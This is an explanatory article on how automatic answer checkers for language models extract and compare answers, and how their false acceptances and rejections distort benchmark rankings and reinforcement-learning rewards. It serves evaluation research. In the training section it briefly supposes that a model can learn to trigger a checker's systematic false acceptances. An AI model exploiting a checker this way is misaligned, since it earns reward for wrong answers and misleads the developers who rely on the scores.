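# Pitfalls of Automated Answer Checking for AI Models

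## What an automatic answer check does and how it can err

An automatic answer check takes a language model's response to a question and returns a verdict, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, without a person reading the response. The program or model that returns the verdict is called a checker, or often a "verifier" in research papers. Many checkers are short programs that look for a final answer in the response and compare it with a stored reference answer. Some run code the model has written against a set of tests. Others are themselves language models, called judges. Developers use the verdicts to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and to train new models.

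Automatic checks are used mostly because they are fast and cheap. A program can compare two numbers in a fraction of a second and do it millions of times, without anyone having to pay a mathematician. Many tasks are also easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei predicts from this that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His "verifier's law" requires that people agree on what a good solution is, that a check takes seconds, that many checks can run at once, and that the result tracks quality closely. Ideally, the check can also rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

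Wei grants that many tasks are not easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet that anyone could propose in one sentence would take years to test. But preparation can make checking easier than solving. Once someone has worked out the answer key to a maths competition, marking answers is trivial.

The law is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it varies by task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well language models solve problems with how well they check solutions. Checking had the larger advantage on Sudoku, a logic problem called 3SAT and two maths benchmarks, but verifying a matrix product offered no comparable shortcut. For software, the asymmetry may be reversing. The Qwen Team (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that coding agents now produce complex solutions without much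 difficulty, and that checking them reliably has become the harder job.

### One response from start to finish

The company Hugging Face used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that included 1,324 hard maths problems. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives a typical problem, which defines an operation # on two numbers by three rules. Combining a number with 0 leaves it unchanged, swapping the two numbers doesn't change the result, and adding 1 to the left-hand number raises the result by the right-hand number plus 1. The task is to work out 11 # 5, and the reference answer is 71.

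The prompt contained the question and five solved examples, each ending with the same sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Suppose a model responds with correct working. By the first two rules, 0 # 5 is 5, and by the third, each increase of 1 on the left adds 6, so eleven increases give 5 + 66 = 71. The model then ends with the same sentence as the examples. In the extraction step, the checker finds that sentence and copies whatever is in the answer slot. In the normalisation step, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, converts the string "71" into a mathematical object, so that different ways of writing the same value give the same result. Finally, the checker compares this object with the reference answer and returns a verdict of 1 because they match.

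Now suppose the same model does the same working but puts its final answer, 71, inside a `\boxed{}` command, as many models do by default. The old leaderboard's checker could not extract boxed answers, so it would have had nothing to compare and would have scored the answer 0.

Each later stage also failed on some answers. For example, Hugging Face reports that the conversion step could not read "100%" or a union of two intervals, and that the comparison step did not accept 0.333333 in place of 1/3.

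The rule used to extract answers from a model's responses can change its score substantially, even when the responses stay the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three plausible extraction rules to one fixed set of responses to GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school-level word problems, and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. Settings applied before the checker runs can also change the score. When Verma cut every response off after eight tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the same model scored 0.08%, compared with 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. The checker worked correctly in that case, since almost none of the cut-off responses had reached an answer, but it would be a mistake to read 0.08% as a measure of mathematical ability.

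A check can also end without a verdict because the program crashes or runs out of time. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave four checkers rewritten versions of reference answers, all mathematically equivalent to the originals. One checker reached a verdict on only 87.3% of them, but all of those verdicts were correct. A pipeline that records a crash as 0 would make this checker look inaccurate, when it actually needs a better parser.

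### Scores and rewards

A benchmark score is the average of the checker's verdicts. If the checker gives a 1 on 662 of the leaderboard's 1,324 problems, the model scores 50%.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a number called the reward for each attempt and shifts towards whatever earned more. For chatbots, the reward used to come mainly from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models, replaced this second model with a checking function and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A response that passes the check earns a fixed reward, and any other response earns nothing. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

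In the most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a response earns credit only by comparison with other responses to the same question. The model writes a group of responses, say eight. The checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

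Finally, it makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25, and the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 while the wrong ones get −0.58. Suppose the checker rejects one of the two right responses over its formatting. The response it still accepts now gets +2.65, and the other seven, including the rejected correct one, get −0.38 each. Training therefore pushes the model away from a correct solution as strongly as from the wrong ones. If the checker rejects both, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

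### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can err by passing a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, or by failing a correct one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong answers that pass. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct answers that fail.

Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, which is 1 − *r*. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it depends on the model under test as well as on the checker. A checker with *a* = 5% and *r* = 10% has a precision close to 99% on a model that is right 80% of the time. The same checker's precision drops to 67% on a model that is right 10% of the time, because that model produces many more wrong answers for the checker to let through.

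Programs that compare maths answers by fixed rules reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct (precision), but that they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average (recall).

Papers on answer checking use the term "false positive" inconsistently. Most use it for a false acceptance and call a false rejection a "false negative". *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), which studies checkers that mark responses against lists of criteria, treats "criterion not met" as the positive result, so its false positives are wrongful rejections. Other papers use "false positive" for a response with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning, for which "unsupported correct answer" is a clearer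 name. A checker that only compares final answers makes no error when it passes such a response, though Gupta and Joshi point out that this becomes an error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

Whether a check is wrong to reject an answer for its formatting also depends on what the designer meant to measure. Failing a boxed 71 is a false rejection if the benchmark is meant to measure mathematics, but fair if it is meant to measure whether models follow instructions.

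One number combines the two error rates. The Youden index, *J*, comes from the evaluation of medical tests:

J = 1 − a − r

A perfect checker has *J* = 1. A checker that passes everything has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so its *J* is 0. A checker that decides by coin toss also has a *J* of 0. If *J* is negative, the checker passes a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

### From true accuracy to observed score

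Let *p* be a model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Passing verdicts come from two places. Correct answers make up a share *p* of the total, and a fraction 1 − *r* of them pass. Wrong answers make up 1 − *p*, and a fraction *a* of them pass. The observed score *s* is the sum:

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − r)p = a + J·p

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for judges, and it holds for any checker with a pass or fail verdict. It describes a straight line. A model that is never right still scores *a*, a model that is always right scores 1 − *r*, and *J* is the slope in between. (With *a* and *r* in hand, one can also run the formula backwards to estimate *p*.)

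The errors cancel when a model's true accuracy *p* equals *a*/(*a* + *r*). The score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, for which the errors cancel at 75%. With this judge, a model that is right 40% of the time scores 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The real gap of 50 points shrinks to 30 because the line has a slope of 0.6.

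If *a* and *r* are the same for every model and *J* is positive, a checker can shrink the differences between models but cannot, apart from chance, put them in the wrong order. However, the rates often differ between models, and this can reverse the order. Suppose a checker never passes a wrong answer, so *a* = 0 and the score is (1 − *r*)*p*. Model A is right 80% of the time but loses 20% of its correct answers to formatting, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Model B is right 70% of the time and loses only 2% of its correct answers, so it scores 0.98 × 0.7 = 68.6%. The weaker model scores 4.6 points higher, and a reader could not detect the error from the two scores alone.

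When Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's old checker and rescored all 3,751 submitted models, the average model gained 4.66 points on the maths problems. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which typically box their answers, almost tripled, and the top 20 for maths changed substantially. The false rejection rate is also likely to depend on a model's ability. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker accepted a smaller share of correct answers as the models it marked got stronger, partly because only strong models solve the problems whose answers are awkward to compare.

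Judges can also reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but raw verdicts from two different judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones for Gemma (*J* of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (*J* of 0.38 and 0.53). Fiedler chose biology to show a bad case. On maths questions, where the two models were nearly tied, the false gap was about 4 points, which would still be enough to mislead someone choosing between them.

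### The same errors in training

When the verdict is used as a reward, a correct response earns 1 − *r* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is 1 − *r* − *a*, which is again *J*, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens under GRPO if errors are random. The model still improves when *J* is above zero, but more slowly. It drifts when *J* is zero and gets steadily worse when *J* is below zero. They then trained a small Qwen model to write Python while corrupting the verdicts by set amounts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below, much as the theory predicts.

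*J* counts the two kinds of error equally, but in practice their effects probably differ. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* argues that false rejection can slow learning but never rewards a failure, whereas false acceptance can reinforce one. The paper does not measure either effect, but experiments by Rad and colleagues offer some support. Gupta and Joshi report that in those experiments, with *J* held at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with clean verdicts.

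The assumption of random errors is the weaker part of the theory. The old leaderboard's checker consistently failed on boxed answers because it could not extract them. A model in training can learn such a pattern. If the pattern is a false rejection, the model can learn to write its answers differently, which does little harm. But a model can also learn to trigger a regular false acceptance, and then even a checker with a high *J* at the start of training may end up rewarding wrong answers.

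## Finding the final answer in free text

Most checkers find the final answer with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For example, a pattern can match "Answer:" and copy the rest of the line. The prompt usually specifies a format, but models often use a different one, as with the boxed answers on the old Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Extraction rules and fallbacks

A checker can look for a marker such as "Answer:", an expression inside `\boxed{}`, the last number in the response or, on multiple-choice questions, a letter. Many programs try several rules in turn and stop at the first one that matches. For GSM8K, Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, used this order:

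1. a number after "####", the benchmark's standard answer marker
2. a number inside `\boxed{}`
3. a number after "the answer is"
4. the last number in the response

A number after "####" is almost certainly the model's answer, but the last number in a response could belong to a side remark, so the checker tries the last-number rule after all the others.

The prompt asked for "####". Tülu 3 8B complied in 99.9% of its responses, but Llama 3.1 8B complied in only 1.6%, and the checker had to fall back on the last number for 76.3% of Llama's responses. Llama scored about 78% with all four rules and would have scored about 1% with only the first. Existing programs differ this much too. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the extraction rules of three evaluation frameworks to Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and got scores of 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%.

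Some programs also search only part of a response. The GSM8K reward code in XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, reads only the last 300 characters, because searching long texts can be slow and the answer usually comes at the end. A correct answer followed by a long comment could therefore receive no reward.

### How extraction fails

The simplest failure occurs when a response lacks the expected answer marker and the checker has no other way to find the answer. Qian and He accepted only boxed answers on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Llama left out the box in 27.7% of its responses and Qwen2.5 7B in 2.6%, and all of these responses counted as wrong. In a later experiment, they added "Final answer: \boxed{" for the model to complete, and the share of Llama's responses without an answer the checker could read fell to 3.3% or less.

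Extraction failure rates vary widely between models and benchmarks. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), regular expressions found no answer in 97.6% of a small EuroLLM model's responses to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but they found one in nearly every response from the 9B version. They failed on 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's responses to the same questions and on 25.2% of its responses to GPQA, a much harder benchmark.

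A response can also contain several candidate answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to the responses of five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. In one response from Qwen3-32B, the strictest rule found no answer. Another rule copied an answer from the middle of the reasoning, and a third, which takes the last single capital letter, returned a "C" that was a unit in the text of an option. Extraction is also harder when a question asks which statement is *not* correct, because the model may call several other options correct as it works. The choice of rule also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3-8B came first under the strictest rule, ahead of the 32B and 14B versions, but the 14B version came first under a looser variant of that rule.

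Sometimes the checker finds the answer but copies extra text with it. An experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint lowers a model's accuracy. Under the planned scoring, the model got 154 of 400 questions right without a hint and none of 400 with one. But the prompt had asked for a citation marker after the answer, and the checker's parser treated the marker as part of the answer. With the markers removed, all 800 responses were correct, so the hint had only changed how often the model added the marker.

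A response that is cut off may contain no final answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave several models a limit of 2,048 tokens. On MATH, 49 of 450 responses from Qwen models were cut off before the final answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, no DeepSeek responses were cut off, and of the five that had been, three were now correct and two were wrong. Yang and Hou recommend reporting cut-off responses separately from wrong answers, since a higher limit can help only with cut-off responses.

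A single setting can make answer extraction fail. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that ended every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break before it had finished reasoning, so the checker received nothing. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before extraction raised its score by 85.9 points. Effects this large are not typical. In the same audit, the choice of extraction rule moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect among the eight affected models was only 1.3 points.

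If the checker finds no answer, the response can either count as wrong or be left out of the average. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), the researchers altered true claims to make them false. On these claims, the original model gave unreadable responses 75.6% of the time, while the fine-tuned models always gave readable ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 23 points among readable responses, but by 79 points when unreadable responses counted as wrong. The choice matters little if extraction almost always works. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a language model to extract answers, with regular expressions as a fallback. This produced a valid answer for 99.9% of about 102,000 responses, so the rest could safely be left out.

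Either a better parser or a clearer prompt can fix many of these failures. *FAER* (2026) compares both fixes on 512 questions. With the original prompt, a better parser raised the score from 77.3% to 85.7% on the same responses. When the prompt included a format instruction, the old parser gave 84.6% and the better one gave 85.0%.

### Three scores for the same responses

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates the effect of extraction from that of comparison. It applies three scoring policies to the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, eight for each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH. The prompt asked the model to end with a line of the form "Answer: ...", but Qwen3's developers had trained it to put final answers in a box, and it often did that and omitted the line.

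| Policy | Where it looks for the answer | How it compares | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Answer:" in the last 300 characters | Exact text, after some tidying | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| B | As A, then `\boxed{}` | As A | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| C | Math-Verify's default rules | Symbolic equivalence | 96.35% | 93.00% |

For the original model, switching from policy A to B adds 59.6 points. Both compare answers the same way, so the whole gain comes from extraction. The model had solved these problems, but policy A failed to extract its answers. Switching from B to C adds another 18.2 points, mainly because C uses an algebra library to test whether two expressions are equal. For example, C accepts 0.5 for 1/2, which B rejects.

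The step from B to C also replaces the extraction rules, so some of the 18.2 points could come from that change. Results on AIME 2024 suggest that this share is small. Every answer in that contest is a whole number, which leaves little room for differences in notation, and the step from B to C added only 2.5 points, compared with 68.3 for the step from A to B.

The prompt may also have affected the reasoning. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tried different format instructions with Qwen3's non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B scored 80.5% on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for a box, 78.7% with no format instruction, and 60.4% when the prompt asked for "Answer:". Across three benchmarks, though, only 9.5% of the responses to the "Answer:" prompt had a correct boxed answer that the checker missed. Sang and colleagues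 conclude that the unfamiliar instruction also made the model reason worse. They may be right, but the checker also applied a stricter text comparison to the "Answer:" responses, which could explain part of the drop.

### When training changes the format

The last column of the table shows the same model after 100 steps of CRISP, a training method for shortening responses. CRISP tells a copy of the model to be concise and trains the original to imitate that copy without being given the instruction itself. A typical response to a MATH-500 problem shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050.

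The measured effect of this training is a gain of 66 points under policy A, a gain of about 8 under policy B, and a loss of about 3 under policy C.

The model had mostly changed how it wrote its answers. It adopted the simpler notation of the concise copy, which made exact text comparison more likely to succeed. It also began to write the "Answer:" line that the prompt had asked for. Adding this line probably explains most of the gain under A, because the gap between A and B fell from 59.6 points to 0.7.

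Policy C lost points because many responses now had the "Answer:" line and no box. Without a box, Math-Verify's default rules could extract only numbers and simple arithmetic expressions, so they missed correct answers such as "Evelyn" or "north". A fourth policy puts whatever follows "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again. This recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses and raised the trained model's score to 96.2%. It raised the original model's score by at most 0.7 points, so the true loss was under one point.

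Using the same scorer before and after training is therefore necessary but not enough. Policies A and C were each applied consistently, and both produced misleading estimates of the change.

### Re-grading the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's leaderboard had the same problem on a larger scale. When a user, ChuckMcSneed, asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why that model's maths score was so low, the leaderboard team replied that the model wasn't using the required final sentence. The team had deliberately kept this rule to test whether models could copy a format from examples as well as do maths, and they expected strong models to manage both. But they had noticed that heavily instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 were losing the ability to copy the format, and they were considering a looser rule.

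In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the old checker with Math-Verify, which could find an answer in an informal sentence such as "So it's 1/9", read matrices and compare sets. Average scores rose by 4.66 points overall, with the largest gains in algebra (8.27) and prealgebra (6.93), where a few models gained nearly 90 points. Hugging Face suggests that these subjects gained most because algebra answers are often sets or matrices. If so, much of the gain came from better parsing and comparison, but it did not measure how much each cause contributed.

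Qwen models' scores more than doubled. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in the maths ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other tasks, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose 200 places or more.

### Multiple-choice questions

The result also depends on how freely the model writes when the answer is a single letter, though a letter should be easier to find than a formula. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 responses from eight small models to multiple-choice questions and record which option each response chose, or that it had no valid answer. They compared these labels with the output of 18 regular expressions, tried in order until one matched. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 100 on their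 scale when agreement is perfect.

When the prompt required "Answer:" followed by a letter, the regular expressions reached a kappa of 97.9. This fell to 90.7 with no required format, and to 84.3 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. People still agreed with each other at 97.0 in that last condition, so the responses usually did contain an identifiable answer. A response without a match counts as wrong, so regular expressions tend to underestimate models' accuracy.

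An older method avoids extraction by checking which letter the model gives the highest probability right after "Answer:". It did even worse without a required format, with a kappa of 74.7, and it cannot be combined with step-by-step reasoning.

Requiring a fixed format makes extraction reliable, but it can lower the score for a different reason. On science and maths questions, the models did about 2.5 points better when they could write freely. A benchmark designer may have to choose between measuring a slightly weaker performance accurately and measuring a stronger one with more errors. (Forcing the format during generation raises a similar problem.)

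### Language models as extractors

A language model can read the whole response and extract the final answer. Yu and colleagues trained a family of models called xFinder for this, using 26,900 examples. xFinder receives the question, the possible answers and the response, and returns either one of the answers or "no valid answer". On 11 tasks that were not in its training data, the smallest version, with 500 million parameters, extracted the right answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best set of regular expressions and 69.6% for GPT-4 without special training for the task.

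The difference in final verdicts was smaller, because a checker can extract the wrong answer and still return the right verdict, for instance when the response was wrong anyway. An 8B version of xFinder led to the right verdict for 97.6% of responses, compared with 88.7% for the best regular expressions. A test on 800 responses cost about $0.02 with the small version of xFinder and $5 with GPT-4.

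Molfese and colleagues confirmed that xFinder agrees with people more often than regular expressions do, with an average kappa of 95.3 against 92.5. But xFinder often missed contradictions between a model's reasoning and its final answer. In one response, the model argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers had labelled such responses as having no valid answer, while xFinder picked a letter. In a test, the 8B version flagged only 1.9% of 1,000 such contradictions, and 10.9% of another 1,000 responses in which the model argued for several answers. Not everyone would count the missed contradictions as errors, since a benchmark could reasonably grade a model on its last answer.

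More seriously, xFinder sometimes solves the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it responses that did not settle on any option. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, the 8B version returned a letter in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording. Between 68% and 75% of those letters were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model under test would have received credit for answers it never gave. The small version returned a letter in 43% to 97% of cases, but only 23% to 29% of those letters were correct, so it was probably guessing.

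Jo and colleagues propose answer regeneration, which needs no specially trained extractor. They give the model the original question and its own full response, add "Answer:", and have it continue without further reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, they take the letter with the highest probability. On MMLU, regeneration raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best of the five extraction rules for each model. Qwen3-32B rose from 82.1% to 87.1% and overtook the 14B version. On GSM8K, regeneration beat the best rule for four of the five models and did slightly worse for Qwen3-8B.

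Jo and colleagues also labelled 300 MMLU responses on which the two methods disagreed, because a higher score does not prove that extraction has improved. Regeneration matched the human labels far more often than the extraction rule did. But in a similar check on GSM8K, regeneration was correct in only 16.3% of disagreements and the extraction rule in 6.1%, so both were wrong in most of them.

Regeneration requires another model call for every response, and the new answer can contradict the model's original one. It also produces an answer when the reasoning was cut off before reaching one, which happened in 3% to 7% of the MMLU responses. Jo and colleagues count this as an advantage, but in those cases the method is giving the model another chance to answer rather than extracting an answer it already gave.

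If a different model regenerates the answer, that model's ability can affect the score. Jo and colleagues found that the choice of model usually made little difference, and even very small models worked well. But R1-Llama-8B, a weaker reasoning model, scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B regenerated them. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both steps.

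## Comparing the answer with the reference

After extracting an answer, a checker has to determine whether it means the same as the reference answer. Programs do this by comparing text, numbers or algebraic expressions. Many start with the method that needs the least computation and move on to the next if it finds no match.

### Text, numbers and algebra

String matching compares two answers character by character. The program first normalises both, for example by deleting spaces and replacing `\dfrac`, a LaTeX command for a large fraction, with the ordinary `\frac`. `\dfrac{1}{2}` then matches `\frac{1}{2}`. But the program does no arithmetic, so it rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

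Numeric comparison turns both answers into decimals and allows a small difference between them. The limit is often relative to the size of the reference answer:

|answer − reference| ≤ tolerance × |reference|

With a relative tolerance of 0.0001, a checker accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which string matching would reject. But the permitted difference grows with the reference answer. It is 0.1 for a reference of 1,000, so 1,001 fails, but 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. In a counting problem, both answers are wrong. A fixed limit of 0.1 would reject 10,001, but it would also accept 0.05 for 0.01. It is probably safer to require an exact match for counts and keep the relative tolerance for measurements and rounded decimals.

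Symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra system, such as SymPy, to test whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero. This works well for rearranged formulas. The physics benchmark PHYBench instead scores answers by how many edits would turn one expression into the other. One of its problems asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, and the reference answer is √6P/18. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that PHYBench gave zero to a model's answer of P/(3√6), which is the same quantity and which an algebra system would have accepted.

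When two answers use different symbols, comparing them requires the symbols' definitions as well as algebra. In another problem from the same audit, a diver slows down under water. The reference answer gives the equation of motion as m·d²x/dt² = −b(dx/dt)², and the model wrote m·dV/dt = −bV². These are identical because V is the diver's speed, dx/dt, but a program can't determine that from the two equations alone. The benchmark's rule-based grader marked the response wrong, although all four parts of the response matched the reference.

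Simplification can also be slow, or fail on complicated expressions. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's equations while the model is still writing. Instead of simplifying, the system substitutes sample numbers for the variables. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 both equal 9 when x is 2. One clear mismatch shows that two expressions are not equal, though expressions that match at a few points may still differ elsewhere.

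Benchmark designers can also avoid symbolic comparison. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. Many of the answers were formulas, so the team added numerical values to the questions and asked for a number. For example, one problem was originally to find the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material. The final version specifies the particle's mass and speed, among other things, and the task is to calculate the rate in two cases. The numbers are easy to compare and hard to guess. But a number also depends on conventions that a formula can leave open. After the final runs, the team found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and had to accept more than one answer.

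### An audit of four checkers

To measure how often a checker rejects correct answers, someone normally has to mark the answers by hand. Xin's rewritten reference answers avoid this, because changes such as adding a space or replacing 1/2 with 2/4 cannot alter their meaning, so any rejection is a false rejection. Changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, test for false acceptance in the same way.

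Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math, and 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in the real data. This produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX (the default) and one that looks only for plain expressions. The other two were a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project and a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance of 0.0001, then SymPy.

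| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 50.3% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 74.1% |

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Both configurations of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed. The two configurations gave different results for 49.9% of the answers, so a benchmark score means little without the checker's settings.

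The string normaliser came first partly because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The normaliser is not meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all 2,696 rewrites of those kinds. Counting them would lower its acceptance rate to about 87%, level with the cascade. Without the synthetic answers, the cascade was slightly ahead, at 88.3% against the normaliser's 87.8%, and the plain-expression configuration was still last at 57.5%.

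The 93% figure also depends on the choice of test cases. About half of the rewrites for that configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation, and such changes may be less common in real responses. Xin did not estimate the effect on any model's score. When real Qwen3 responses were graded with the policies from the previous section, Math-Verify accepted many correct answers that text comparison had rejected, whereas the two methods rank in the opposite order in this table.

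The audit also confirmed the problem with relative tolerance. Xin added 1 to 1,287 whole-number answers. The cascade rejected every altered answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, while the other three checkers rejected them all. Overall, the cascade accepted 16.0%, but that average reflects the share of large numbers in the test more than the quality of the checker, and the error would never appear on a benchmark with only small answers.

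### Crashes are not rejections

The cascade crashed on every correct answer it failed to accept, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 sets. A developer who mistook these crashes for rejections might loosen the tolerance, which would let more wrong answers through without preventing the crashes.

Counting crashes as rejections can also make a checker look better than it is. A checker that crashes on every wrong answer would have a false acceptance rate of zero without having judged any of them. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs on which the checker returned a verdict, and calculates error rates only from those verdicts. To allow this, the program ran each comparison in its own process with a five-second limit and recorded crashes and timeouts separately.

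How to handle a crash depends on what the checker is used for. The system in *Catch It Where It Happens* distinguishes equations that fail the check from those it cannot evaluate and those that time out, and it interrupts the model only for a failure. In an evaluation, the team can retry the comparison or pass it to another checker. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) instead scored an answer as incorrect when the call to its grader failed, which happened only once and hardly affected the result. In training, though, the same policy would penalise every correct answer written in a form that crashes the parser.

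### When equivalence depends on the question

A program cannot always tell whether an answer matches the reference by comparing the two alone, because the match can depend on the question. If the reference answer is 1 + π, then 1 + 3.14 is wrong when the question asks for an exact value, but may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded result. Similarly, "6.79" without a unit is a complete answer if the question asked for a torque in newton metres, but not if it left the unit open.

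In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) tried to learn these conventions from a checker's mistakes. They ran a judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped its recurring errors. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then proposed a rule for each group, such as accepting a number without its unit if the question specifies the unit. A rule can return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and they kept it only if it added no wrong verdicts on the 5,000 examples. The finished checker tries the rules first and calls the judge only if all of them abstain.

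On four benchmarks of labelled answers, exact matching was right 57.4% of the time on average, and Math-Verify was right 65.8% of the time. Both would do better on ordinary maths, because the benchmarks include science questions and deliberately difficult cases. The judge alone was right 91.3% of the time, and adding the rules raised this to 93.1%. The rules decided 32% of cases without a call to the judge and corrected 149 of the judge's errors.

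The gain over the judge alone is therefore modest, but the rules take little compute, and a person can read and edit them. There may also be little room for further improvement. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between their checker and the benchmarks' labels, and 53 involved an ambiguous case or a problem with the label.

### How many rejected answers are correct

Rewritten reference answers show which forms a checker cannot handle, but not how often models use those forms. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a checker on real responses. A 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek answered each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times, and Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training, marked the responses. Prime rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer, so a missing box was not the cause. Two language models then compared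 each of these answers with the reference, and both marked it correct in 87,000 cases (38.5%). The researchers checked 200 of those cases by hand and agreed with the models on all but one.

This 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false rejection rate. The model gave about a million responses. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, Prime rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found for similar programs. The share of rejections that are mistaken also rises with the model's accuracy. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and every wrong one. Then 4% of its rejections are mistaken for a model that is right 30% of the time, and 29% for a model that is right 80% of the time.

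The causes also differed from those in Xin's audit. The most common was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. A better whitespace rule would fix only some of these.

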